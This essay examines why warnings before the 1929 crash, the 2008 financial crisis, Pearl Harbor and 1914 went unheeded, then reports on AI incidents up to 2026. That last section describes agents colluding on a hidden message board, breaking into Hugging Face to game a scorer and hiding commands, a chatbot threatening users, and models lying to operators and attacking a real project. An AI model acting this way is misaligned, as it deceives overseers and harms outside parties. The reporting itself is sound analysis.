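In late 1929 and early 1930, commentators expected a further decline. After that they consistently predicted a recovery, as the textbooks of the time had taught them to. Forecasters believed that business moved in regular cycles, so if they judged activity to be below normal, they expected it to rise. Bad news could therefore strengthen the case for an upturn. *Methodological issues in forecasting* (Goldfarb, Stekler and David, 2005) found that forecasts from late 1930 were extremely optimistic about 1931, when industrial production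 fell by another 16 percent.

Commodity traders, who had money at stake, were also surprised by the fall in prices. A futures contract fixes a price today for cotton or wheat to be delivered months later, so that price partly reflects what traders expect. The economist James Hamilton used these contracts to estimate how much of the fall in American prices people had foreseen. According to Klug and colleagues' summary of his results, people expected only about a tenth of the fall in the first year of the Depression, and about half of the fall in 1931 and 1932.

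Another economist, Stephen Cecchetti, disagreed. He showed that price changes in this period tended to continue in the same direction, so a simple rule would have led people to expect further falls. Klug and colleagues think both views could be right. People could have predicted much of the fall in prices from recent figures, as shippers could have predicted their need for freight cars, but the futures contracts suggest that people did not predict it.

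Officials had their own reasons for thinking that the danger had passed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had kept the October crash from spreading to the banks, and it cut its lending rate from 6 percent to 2.5 percent by June 1930. The Federal Reserve judged its policy partly by market interest rates and partly by how much banks borrowed from it. Both were low, so officials concluded that money was plentiful.

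Both signs were misleading. Frightened banks were reluctant to borrow however badly they needed the money, and falling prices made loans expensive even at low interest rates. Fisher's own index of commodity prices fell by 11 percent between June 1929 and June 1930. If prices kept falling at that rate, a merchant who borrowed for a year at 2.5 percent would have to repay about 15 percent more in goods than he borrowed (1.025/0.89 ≈ 1.15). The Federal Reserve responded properly to the crash, which everyone could see, but did much less about the bank failures and falling prices that turned a recession into the Depression.

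### Subprime lenders fail

The first conspicuous losses of the 2008 crisis were at HSBC, a British bank and one of the largest in the world. On 7 February 2007 it warned that bad loans from the previous year would cost it about $10.6 billion, a fifth more than analysts had expected, mainly because of American subprime mortgages. HSBC had bought a large American consumer lender four years earlier, so investors could blame that one purchase. Several big subprime lenders soon went bankrupt, including New Century, the largest. According to Econlib, people at the time spoke of a "sub-prime mortgage crisis" that was confined to a few marginal institutions.

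On 28 March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee that the effect of subprime losses on the wider economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained".

The size of the subprime market seemed to support him. Subprime loans then totaled about $1.3 trillion, while American shares were worth nearly $20 trillion. Even if investors lost 22 percent of the loans, the share that analysts in 2012 expected typical pools from 2005 to lose, the $286 billion loss would equal a fall of about 1.5 percent in share prices. Share prices fall that much in most years without harming banks.

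The calculation estimates the total loss without identifying who would bear it. Banks and funds had bought mortgage bonds with money borrowed for days or weeks at a time, and their lenders could not tell which of them held the worst bonds. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage bonds. Within hours banks were reluctant to lend to one another, much as Rajan had warned two years earlier.

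Two days earlier, the Federal Reserve had left its main interest rate at 5.25 percent and said inflation was its biggest concern. By 17 August it was offering banks cheaper and longer loans. Officials reacted quickly to this failure and to the ones that followed, as the table shows, but each time they left an important weakness in place.

| Failure | What officials changed | What stayed the same |
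|---|---|---|
| HSBC and New Century, February to April 2007 | Regulators issued stricter guidance for new subprime loans | Banks and funds still held bonds based on the old loans |
| Money markets, August 2007 | Central banks lent heavily to banks, and the Federal Reserve cut its rate to 4.25 percent by December | Large banks went on paying dividends while their losses grew |
| Bear Stearns, March 2008 | The Federal Reserve supported a takeover, began lending to investment banks and cut its rate to 2 percent by the end of April | There was still no special legal procedure for winding up a failing investment bank |
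| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | The government rescued AIG, guaranteed money market funds and obtained $700 billion from Congress | The Federal Reserve kept its rate at 2 percent until 8 October |

### Thirteen months between August 2007 and Lehman

After August 2007, central bankers mostly treated the trouble as a shortage of cash. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $96 of debts, which leaves $4 of capital. If its depositors panic, a central bank loan lets it pay them and wait for calm. But if its mortgage bonds lose $5 in value, it has $95 of assets and $96 of debts. A $10 loan from the central bank raises these figures to $105 and $106, so the bank is still $1 short and needs new capital.

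Several banks raised capital by selling large stakes to foreign governments' investment funds in late 2007 and early 2008, and Lehman raised $6 billion in June 2008, but this was not enough to cover losses that were still growing. Stock market investors were also slow to see the danger. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 9 October 2007, two months after the money markets seized up.

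Bear Stearns was the clearest warning shot of the three crises. In March 2008 the large investment bank lost its funding within days because it had borrowed for short periods against mortgage bonds. Lehman was bigger and did business in much the same way. On 16 March JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear Stearns with the Federal Reserve's help, and Bear's lenders lost no money.

This rescue prevented a disaster in March, but it may have made the one in September worse, because officials and investors could draw opposite lessons from it. Bernanke told the Senate in September that Lehman's troubles had been well known for some time, so investors had had time to protect themselves. But investors who had watched the government protect Bear Stearns's lenders had good reason to expect the same for Lehman's. The Reserve Primary Fund, which many Americans considered as safe as a bank account, still held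 $785 million of Lehman's debt when the firm went bankrupt.

Conversable Economist's *What Was the Federal Reserve Thinking in Summer 2008* (2014) lists other events of that September. The government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and shares in the Reserve Primary Fund fell below the $1 that investors had paid for them. After that, hardly anyone called the problem contained. Congress approved the $700 billion rescue in early October. A failure had finally prompted a response on the scale of the danger, but it came too late to serve as a warning because the disaster was already happening.

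### What officials told one another

Researchers can use the Federal Reserve's transcripts to check how its officials understood these events as they happened. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) examined why the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had been so slow to recognize the collapse. They used topic modelling, in which a computer program finds groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "mortgage", "lender" and "default". They interpreted each group as a topic and measured how much of each meeting it took up. They also read the transcripts closely to check that the results made sense.

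*Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, an earlier version of the work, describes the results for meetings from 2000 to 2008. Macroeconomic topics, such as growth, inflation and employment, dominated the discussions throughout. Members also talked about house prices, subprime loans and the securities that banks made from those loans, but as separate subjects. To see the crisis coming, they would have had to connect falling house prices with banks' willingness to lend. Even after Lehman's bankruptcy, the committee showed surprisingly little awareness of how serious the situation was.

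The transcripts are good evidence of what members said, but topics could look separate in them partly because the agenda separated them. Staff usually reported on markets first, then on the economy, and members discussed interest rates afterwards. The Federal Reserve also organized much of its emergency lending outside these meetings, so the officials who understood the danger best may have had some of their most important discussions elsewhere.

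In *What Were They Thinking?*, Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015; summarized on VoxEU) found a similar gap in the Federal Reserve's published work. The Fed published between 1,000 and 1,500 documents a year, and very few discussed risks to the financial system as a whole, even after the crisis. Only 12 of 14,253 documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998 after borrowing enormous sums. The New York Fed feared wider damage and handled the near miss well, persuading a group of banks to rescue the fund. The count excludes confidential work, but if the episode had changed how the Fed thought about risk, published documents should have mentioned it more than about once a year.

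The committee's defenders can reply that it acted reasonably on what it knew. It met on 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman went bankrupt, and voted unanimously to leave interest rates at 2 percent. The latest official estimate at the time was that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.3 percent that spring. Consumer prices had risen more than 5 percent in a year, mainly because of oil and food, and cutting rates could have made inflation worse. The economists who officially date American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier.

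Fair and colleagues defended Harvard and Fisher in much the same way, and the defence has some merit. The committee's standard figures described the economy weeks or months earlier, and holding rates steady was sensible given those figures. In his memoirs, Bernanke nevertheless called the decision a mistake.

The defence is weaker for the committee's failure to connect the parts of the crisis, because some people at the same meetings did connect them. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* counts five people who broadly understood the situation, including William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed and Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed. Hindsight makes them easier to pick out, but their remarks were recorded before the outcome was clear. Dudley's job was to watch the markets where banks were struggling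 to borrow, so he saw the trouble well before it showed up in the figures for growth and jobs. None of the three had a vote on the committee that year, and Dudley attended its meetings as a member of staff.

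## False alarms, hindsight and what the signals were worth at the time

If prices had soared after 2008, historians would now quote not Dudley, Yellen and Rosengren but the Federal Reserve officials who worried about inflation. A sceptic can say much the same about Durnovo, Babson and Shiller, whom we remember because their predictions came true. On this view, the signs before 1914, 1929 and 2008 look clear only because we know which ones mattered, and it is unfair to say people ignored them.

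### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested part of this argument in 1975, in experiments with students at two Israeli universities. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints his original paper. In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains.

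One group of students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Only one of those groups read the real outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
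| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy, and repeated the test for two of the four events with different students. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds they gave changed most when the reported outcome was an unlikely one.

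The endings also changed how relevant students thought each fact was, which they rated on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.8 among students who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkas had. Knowing that a disaster happened may similarly change which earlier facts people see as warning signs.

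A British victory is some evidence that the British had a good chance of winning, so a higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake. In the second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability in 13 of 16 cases, and the average difference was 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students had to guess how students who did not know the ending had answered. For the ending they had read, their guesses were on average 8.7 points higher than those of students who had read none. A historian or an official commission has to make the same kind of guess about what other people could have known.

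Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people, eleven times as many as he had, and found the bias again, so it is probably not an accident of small groups. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. The failures are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact figures.

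Fischhoff's figures give the sceptic only limited support. A hindsight bias of about ten percentage points can make a one-in-three chance look almost even, but it cannot make an invisible danger look obvious. It also cannot change an estimate written down beforehand, such as the 5 percent chance that Lehman's analysts gave a housing meltdown.

Hindsight can still affect which documents we look for. A historian of the mortgage crisis reads Lehman's report on house prices and skips the hundreds of reports on oil, airlines and the dollar that occupied people at the time.

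### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organization RAND, made this point about the Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 in her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) sums up her explanation as a failure to see the signals amid the noise. A signal, in her sense, is evidence that points to a particular danger. Noise is all the other evidence that arrives with it and is irrelevant or points somewhere else.

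In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and by late November Washington expected Japan to attack somewhere soon. But the navy's war warning of 27 November listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. The army in Hawaii was more worried about sabotage, so it parked its aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators saw a large group of planes approaching, and the officer who took their call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

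Each of these people had a plausible reason for what they believed. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's observation that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it. The noise that obscures a signal can also be good evidence of a different danger. London journalists in early July 1914 had reason to worry about Ireland, and economists in 2005 had reason to worry about American borrowing from China.

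Noise is a better excuse for missing the time and place of an attack than for being unprepared. The commanders in Hawaii knew that war with Japan was close, and they could have flown more patrols without knowing where Japan would strike. Wohlstetter drew a similar conclusion: "Since no magic will provide certainty, our plans must work without it".

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, describes a meeting at which military planners tried to define an unambiguous warning of war. Each officer offered an example of an unmistakable sign, and all the others disputed it. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they began. If people from the same profession working on the same plan could not agree on such a sign, a government that waits for one nobody disputes may still be waiting when the war starts.

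### What a fairly good signal is worth

A signal may stand out from the noise and still leave a disaster unlikely, because disasters are rare. Suppose that a crisis begins in 2 percent of years, and that a certain sign is present before 80 percent of crises but also in 20 percent of quiet years. In 1,000 years there would be 20 crises, 16 of them with the sign, and 980 quiet years, 196 of them with the sign. So someone who sees the sign is in one of 212 such years, and only 16 of those lead to a crisis. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

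P(crisis given the sign) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.212 ≈ 7.5%

The sign makes a crisis almost four times as likely, but a quiet year is still much more likely than a crisis. It gives about twelve false alarms for each real crisis (196/16), so a forecaster who dismisses it every time will be right in more than 92 percent of the years when it appears. Investors who had heard Babson predict a crash since the mid-1920s therefore had some reason to dismiss his warning in September 1929.

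Several signs together can be much stronger evidence than one. If a second sign is as reliable as the first and independent of it, the chance of a crisis rises to about 25 percent. If the second sign only repeats the first, as when two newspapers quote the same banker, the chance stays at 7.5 percent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, examines how an intelligence analyst should decide whether to alert a superior now or wait to learn more. The right choice depends partly on whether the signals are independent. A commission that lists thirty warnings after a disaster can easily make them look like thirty independent pieces of evidence.

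A hypothetical merchant would lose $100,000 in a crisis and can insure against the whole loss for $3,000 a year. If he knows nothing about the sign, his expected loss that year is $2,000, which is less than the insurance costs. If he sees the sign, his expected loss is $7,500, and he should buy the insurance even if he agrees with the forecaster that there will probably be no crisis.

If the merchant insures every time he sees the sign, he will buy about thirteen policies for each crisis, spending nearly $40,000 to avoid a loss of $100,000. That is a good bargain, but it will feel like a bad one for most of his life, and he may well give up after the tenth false alarm. If losing $100,000 would ruin him, he should be willing to pay even more, because he could not make up the loss in later years.

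### When nobody knows the odds

This calculation assumes a yearly risk of 2 percent. Keynes, whose view Ferguson borrowed, thought there was no scientific basis for calculating such a figure for some kinds of event. His article *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes 1937), which defended his book of almost the same name, distinguished uncertainty from ordinary risk. His first example of uncertainty was the prospect of a European war, followed by the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. He did not count roulette as uncertain, because anyone can work out the odds, and he considered even the weather only moderately uncertain.

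People still have to make decisions about them, and Keynes described three habits that help them do so:

- They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience justifies, and largely disregard changes whose nature they cannot foresee.
- They assume that current prices and output reflect a correct view of what is coming.
- They distrust their own judgement and fall back on other people's, so they try to do what the majority does.

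Investors in the summer of 1914 fit this description well, because they trusted past compromises, calm bond prices and one another. The potential investor who stayed out of John Paulson's fund because the mortgage specialists were optimistic likewise relied on other people's confidence.

Copying others is often sensible, since they may know something you don't, but it works only if some of them have examined the evidence themselves. If a thousand investors are each calm because the other 999 are, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one person's opinion. Keynes also thought that views with so weak a basis could change suddenly and violently. That is a fair description of the last week of July 1914, when investors, still copying one another, went from calm to panic.

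Keynes gives the sceptic a strong reply to anyone who says that people in 1914 should have known the odds, but people can sometimes decide what to do without knowing them. In a year with the sign, the merchant's insurance is worth $3,000 as long as the usual risk of a crisis is above about 0.8 percent, because the sign raises a risk of 0.8 percent to about 3 percent. He can therefore know enough to insure even if he has no idea whether the usual risk is 1 percent or 10 percent.

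### Credit booms that ended in crisis

Finally, sceptics argue that nobody could tell a dangerous boom from a harmless one in advance. Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2008, later wrote that financial crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". We can test this claim only by counting both the booms that ended badly and the booms that ended quietly, which lists of successful forecasters leave out.

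*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) did this for 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. It defined a "red zone" for businesses and another for households. A country was in the business red zone if, over three years, the growth in its business debt relative to the size of its economy was in the top fifth of all observations and the rise in its share prices was in the top third. The household red zone combined household debt with house prices in the same way.

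A financial crisis began within three years in about 40 percent of red-zone cases, compared with about 7 percent when neither debt nor prices were growing quickly. Rapid debt growth alone was a much weaker signal. The table shows how often each alarm was correct, meaning that a crisis began within the next three years. The last row uses the researchers' "yellow zone", which has lower thresholds for debt and price growth.

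| Alarm | Crises that followed an alarm | Non-crisis years that followed an alarm | Alarms followed by a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 20 of 50 (40%) | 11% | 45% |
| Household red zone | 21 of 44 (48%) | 16% | 37% |
| Either red zone | 32 of 50 (64%) | 21% | 36% |
| Both red zones at once | 7 of 44 (16%) | 3% | 79% |
| Either yellow zone | 41 of 50 (82%) | 59% | 20% |

Officials can't keep both false alarms and missed crises low. An official who waited for both red zones at once would usually be right, but would miss five out of six crises. One who reacted to every yellow zone would catch most crises, but four out of five of those reactions would be to false alarms.

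The alarm for either red zone is similar to the sign in the Bayes example, but it preceded 64 percent of crises instead of 80, with almost the same share of false alarms. In any single year after such an alarm, the chance that a crisis began was only about 11 percent (32 of 294 years). The 36 percent figure is higher because it covers three years. Financial crises were also fairly common, beginning in 4 percent of all the years in the sample, which raises the chance that one follows an alarm.

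The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Taking into account how many other countries were also in a red zone, Greenwood and colleagues estimate that the chance of an American crisis within three years rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006. The 2006 figure is far above the 5 percent chance that Lehman's analysts gave their meltdown scenario, though the two numbers measure different events.

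Hindsight could have affected this work too, since the researchers knew when the crises happened and used data from the whole period to decide what counted as fast growth. When they judged each year using only the data available by then, the extra risk in the business red zone fell from 38 to 34 percentage points, and in the household red zone from 30 to 24. Leaving out everything after 2000 barely changed the result for businesses and strengthened the one for households. The basic idea had also been published before the 2008 crisis, in 2002, when Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe showed that rapid growth in credit and asset prices preceded banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999.

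However, an official following the household signal in 2005 would have seen the statistical evidence for it weaken just before the crisis, because several countries had entered the red zone without yet having a crisis. The economy also tends to look healthy at this stage. No country in the sample had a severe recession in the first year after entering the business red zone, but 40 percent had one within four years.

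Greenwood and colleagues also consider whether acting on such an alarm is worth the cost. They assume that a crisis costs one and a half years' output in total. They consider a rule that makes banks hold much more capital, which reduces the severity of a crisis by 30 percent but costs 1 percent of output a year for two years if the alarm is false. With a 36 percent chance of a crisis, the expected saving is about 16 percent of a year's output (0.36 × 0.3 × 1.5), while the expected cost of a false alarm is just over 1 percent (0.64 × 0.02). In their model, a government should act on at least some such alarms if the rule would reduce the severity of a crisis by more than about 2 percent.

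The researchers chose the 30 percent figure for illustration and acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of how much such rules help or hurt. They also take the quite normal growth after false alarms as a hint that acting on one by mistake would cost little. The hint is weak, because normal growth after a harmless boom doesn't show that governments could have restrained the boom at little cost. But the estimated saving is so much larger than the estimated cost that the case for acting would hold even if either figure were far off.

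This is a good answer to Geithner about 2008, unless he meant that nobody could predict which month the crisis would start or which bank would fail first. It is a much weaker answer about 1929, because the sample starts in 1950 and an economist in 1929 did not have half a century of comparable figures from dozens of countries.

### War warnings in the newspapers

Newspapers make a similar test possible for war, because they record how people interpreted events before anyone knew which tensions would lead to war. In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) used a century of newspaper articles to build a weekly index of the risk of war, and compared it with more than 200 wars since 1900. The number of conflict-related reports rose sharply before wars began. Using only information available at the time, the index could predict the start of a war within the next few months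 with up to 85 percent confidence. Its predictions were useful more than a year before wars between countries and six months before civil wars.

In a conference abstract with the same title, Chadefaux reported that the method covered 166 countries and forecast more than 70 percent of large wars, with false alarms in 16 percent of observations. If the index covered all 166 countries in a given week, it would wrongly warn of war in about 27 of them (0.16 × 166), while only about two wars a year have begun worldwide on average since 1900. Many of the false alarms would concern the same few tense countries week after week, so a diplomat could use the index to decide which countries to watch, but not to tell which one was about to fight.

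Later researchers have improved on this by looking at the topics that newspapers drop. Barcelona School of Economics' *Can machine learning help policymakers detect conflict?* describes a model by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh that sorts articles into 15 topics. Before a conflict, newspapers print more about fighting and less about subjects such as economics and legal procedures. The model predicts about 80 percent of civil wars. Local readers would be much less likely to notice the missing articles than the alarming ones.

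Useful warnings are often undramatic. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in crowds, where people crush one another without meaning to. By the time someone falls or calls for help, it is usually too late for organizers to respond. The best indicator is crowd density, which becomes dangerous somewhere between four and seven people per square metre, while everyone is still standing.

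This shows that published reports contained information about the risk of war in general, and that the sceptic is wrong to treat all warnings as noise. But Europeans should not necessarily have expected war in July 1914, because newspapers were also full of tension during the earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans. An index of this kind would probably have given several false alarms before the war.

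### Careless, unlucky, or careless about the stakes

When people say that someone "ignored" a warning, they may mean that he never considered it properly. But he may have judged the evidence reasonably and been unlucky. Or he may have been right that a disaster was unlikely, but careless about what it would do to him or to others.

Many investors in early July 1914 are best described as unlucky, because they knew nothing of Austria-Hungary's plans. So are the Harvard forecasters in November 1929, whose charts by then showed no warning signs. The companies that still overestimated how many freight cars they needed in 1932 are better described as simply careless. Lehman's analysts were also partly careless about the odds, because they were so confident that house prices would keep rising.

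But suppose their 5 percent was correct. A bank with $4 of capital for every $100 of assets fails if it loses more than 4 percent of those assets, so if it buys large amounts of lower-ranked mortgage bonds, it accepts roughly a one-in-twenty chance of bankruptcy. One could see that this was reckless without predicting a crash. The same reasoning applies to European governments. A diplomat who saw an 8 percent chance of the next crisis leading to a general war was probably right to expect peace, but if the war would kill 10 million soldiers, that chance amounted to 800,000 expected deaths (0.08 × 10 million).

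The criticism that best withstands the sceptic's objections is that people were careless about the stakes. It does not depend on hindsight, because it is based on the odds that people gave at the time. People could meet this standard, as stockbrokers did in 1929 when they demanded larger deposits without being sure of a crash.

The sceptic still has a serious objection to precautions that work against only one danger. Nobody can prepare for every unlikely disaster, and in 2005 a bank might have spent its money guarding against a collapse of the dollar. The objection is weaker against bank capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause. Governments in July 1914 had no precaution with so few drawbacks, because they feared that if they waited, their rivals would not.

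## How AI incidents since 2023 have been received

Hindsight can't yet distort our view of AI incidents, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe will follow. We can record what people believe now, but we can't yet tell which incidents are warnings of something larger.

### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations it threatened users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. It also wrote about engineering deadly viruses, obtaining nuclear access codes and turning people against one another. *If Anyone Builds It* lists these messages among several warning signs and says the world did nothing in response.

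Within two weeks, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, because the strangest messages came late in long exchanges. The limit made the behaviour rarer but did not reveal its cause. Most people found the messages funny or took them for a fault in a new product, and they had some reason to, since the chatbot could not carry out its threats. Their reaction led Gwern to argue that whether something counts as a warning shot is a matter of interpretation.

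The next month, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. The letter cited the growing abilities of AI in general and did not mention Bing. No major laboratory agreed to the pause. Many people had noticed the chatbot's threats, but few believed they were a sign of danger.

### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group the company linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to try to spy on about thirty companies and government agencies. According to its report, *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attempts succeeded against only a few targets, and Claude sometimes falsely told its operators that it had found secrets.

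US Senator Chris Murphy took the report as proof that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being played by people who wanted rules that would shut out freely available models. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check its claims.

Anthropic closed the accounts, improved its detection and warned the targets. It also argued that defenders need the same abilities that had helped the attackers, so it saw no reason to stop developing them. This was a sensible response to a crime. It did little about the danger of AI escaping human control, but the campaign was weak evidence of that danger because people had directed it.

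### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

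The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They already knew how to produce the answers but believed an automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they were wrong about the scorer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

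Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. Many recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

OpenAI had about two months to notice the danger. An agent first left a note for others on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the May discovery was. The security team closed a weakness, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

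Some staff noticed the signal in May, but those who could have stopped the tests did not recognize it as a sign of lost control. They treated the July failure as an ordinary security fault. American regulators had made a similar mistake in 2007, when they tightened the rules for new subprime loans while banks still held bonds backed by earlier loans.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim benefits from hindsight, because researchers adjusted their monitors during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour they had found. But OpenAI had monitors of this type before July and did not run them on these tests, which it could have done without hindsight.

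### One breach, several explanations

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, describes three different reactions from the first week. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI saw the break-in as evidence that superintelligent AI would be a threat and renewed his call for an international ban. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI's engineering. One of them, Dan Guido, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

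Klonick, a law professor, sided mostly with the engineers and objected that OpenAI had turned an apology into an advertisement by describing its models as so determined that they fought their way out. Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute, made a similar complaint to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. She called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and said it understated how serious the matter was.

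Later evidence supports both the engineers and the people who feared the models. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its public product could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems during this test more than a hundredfold, so the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. But the agents also found previously unknown security flaws, divided up the work and persuaded one another to take risks, though nobody had trained them to attack a real company. Weak containment would explain how they got out, but not why hundreds of them cooperated afterwards.

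Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller, perhaps a few agents that had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she judges that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She also doubts that the next warning will be as clear. These agents researched ways to falsify their own records, but only to fool an automated scorer, and agents trying to fool people could hide their actions better.

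Cotra had better access than almost any other outsider, but it was still limited. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. Her "halfway" is also a personal judgement that isn't based on a defined scale. The investigators found disguised commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, which is firmer evidence because others with access to the records could check it.

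Many members of the public dismissed the affair. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton sorts the replies he received on the social network Bluesky. Some people said the attack was a marketing stunt. Others said there was nothing to fear because a program has no intentions, or that the models were only repeating hacker stories from their training data. Newton answers that a company whose data has been stolen will not much care whether the thief had intentions. Angry replies to one journalist are a poor sample of public opinion, and Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. But the replies show how someone can notice an incident and still find a reason not to worry.

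### A British test that reached a real target

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. It was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

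The institute then replayed the situation many times. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it did not simply lack the relevant moral knowledge. It may still have doubted that the target was real.

Neither the institute nor the developer played this down. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of the UK AISI Cybertesting Incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or only better at recognizing tests. The people in charge noticed and believed this signal, but it is too early to say whether they will act on it effectively, because both reports date from October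 2026.

### What the break-in changed

A response that follows an incident might have happened anyway. The table lists the main responses people have linked to the events of July 2026 and shows how far the Hugging Face break-in can explain each one.

| Response | Date | Part played by the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on frontier AI, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | None |
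| Anthropic's call for the option of a worldwide slowdown | 4 June 2026 | None |
| American export controls on Anthropic's best models | June 2026 | None |
| Illinois's law, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Probably little |
| Training pause and new monitoring rules at OpenAI | July and August 2026 | Direct cause |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | 22 July 2026 | Explains the timing |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia | 27 July 2026 | Gave it an argument |
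| "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI employees | 28 July 2026 | Uncertain |
| California's suit against OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | Direct cause |

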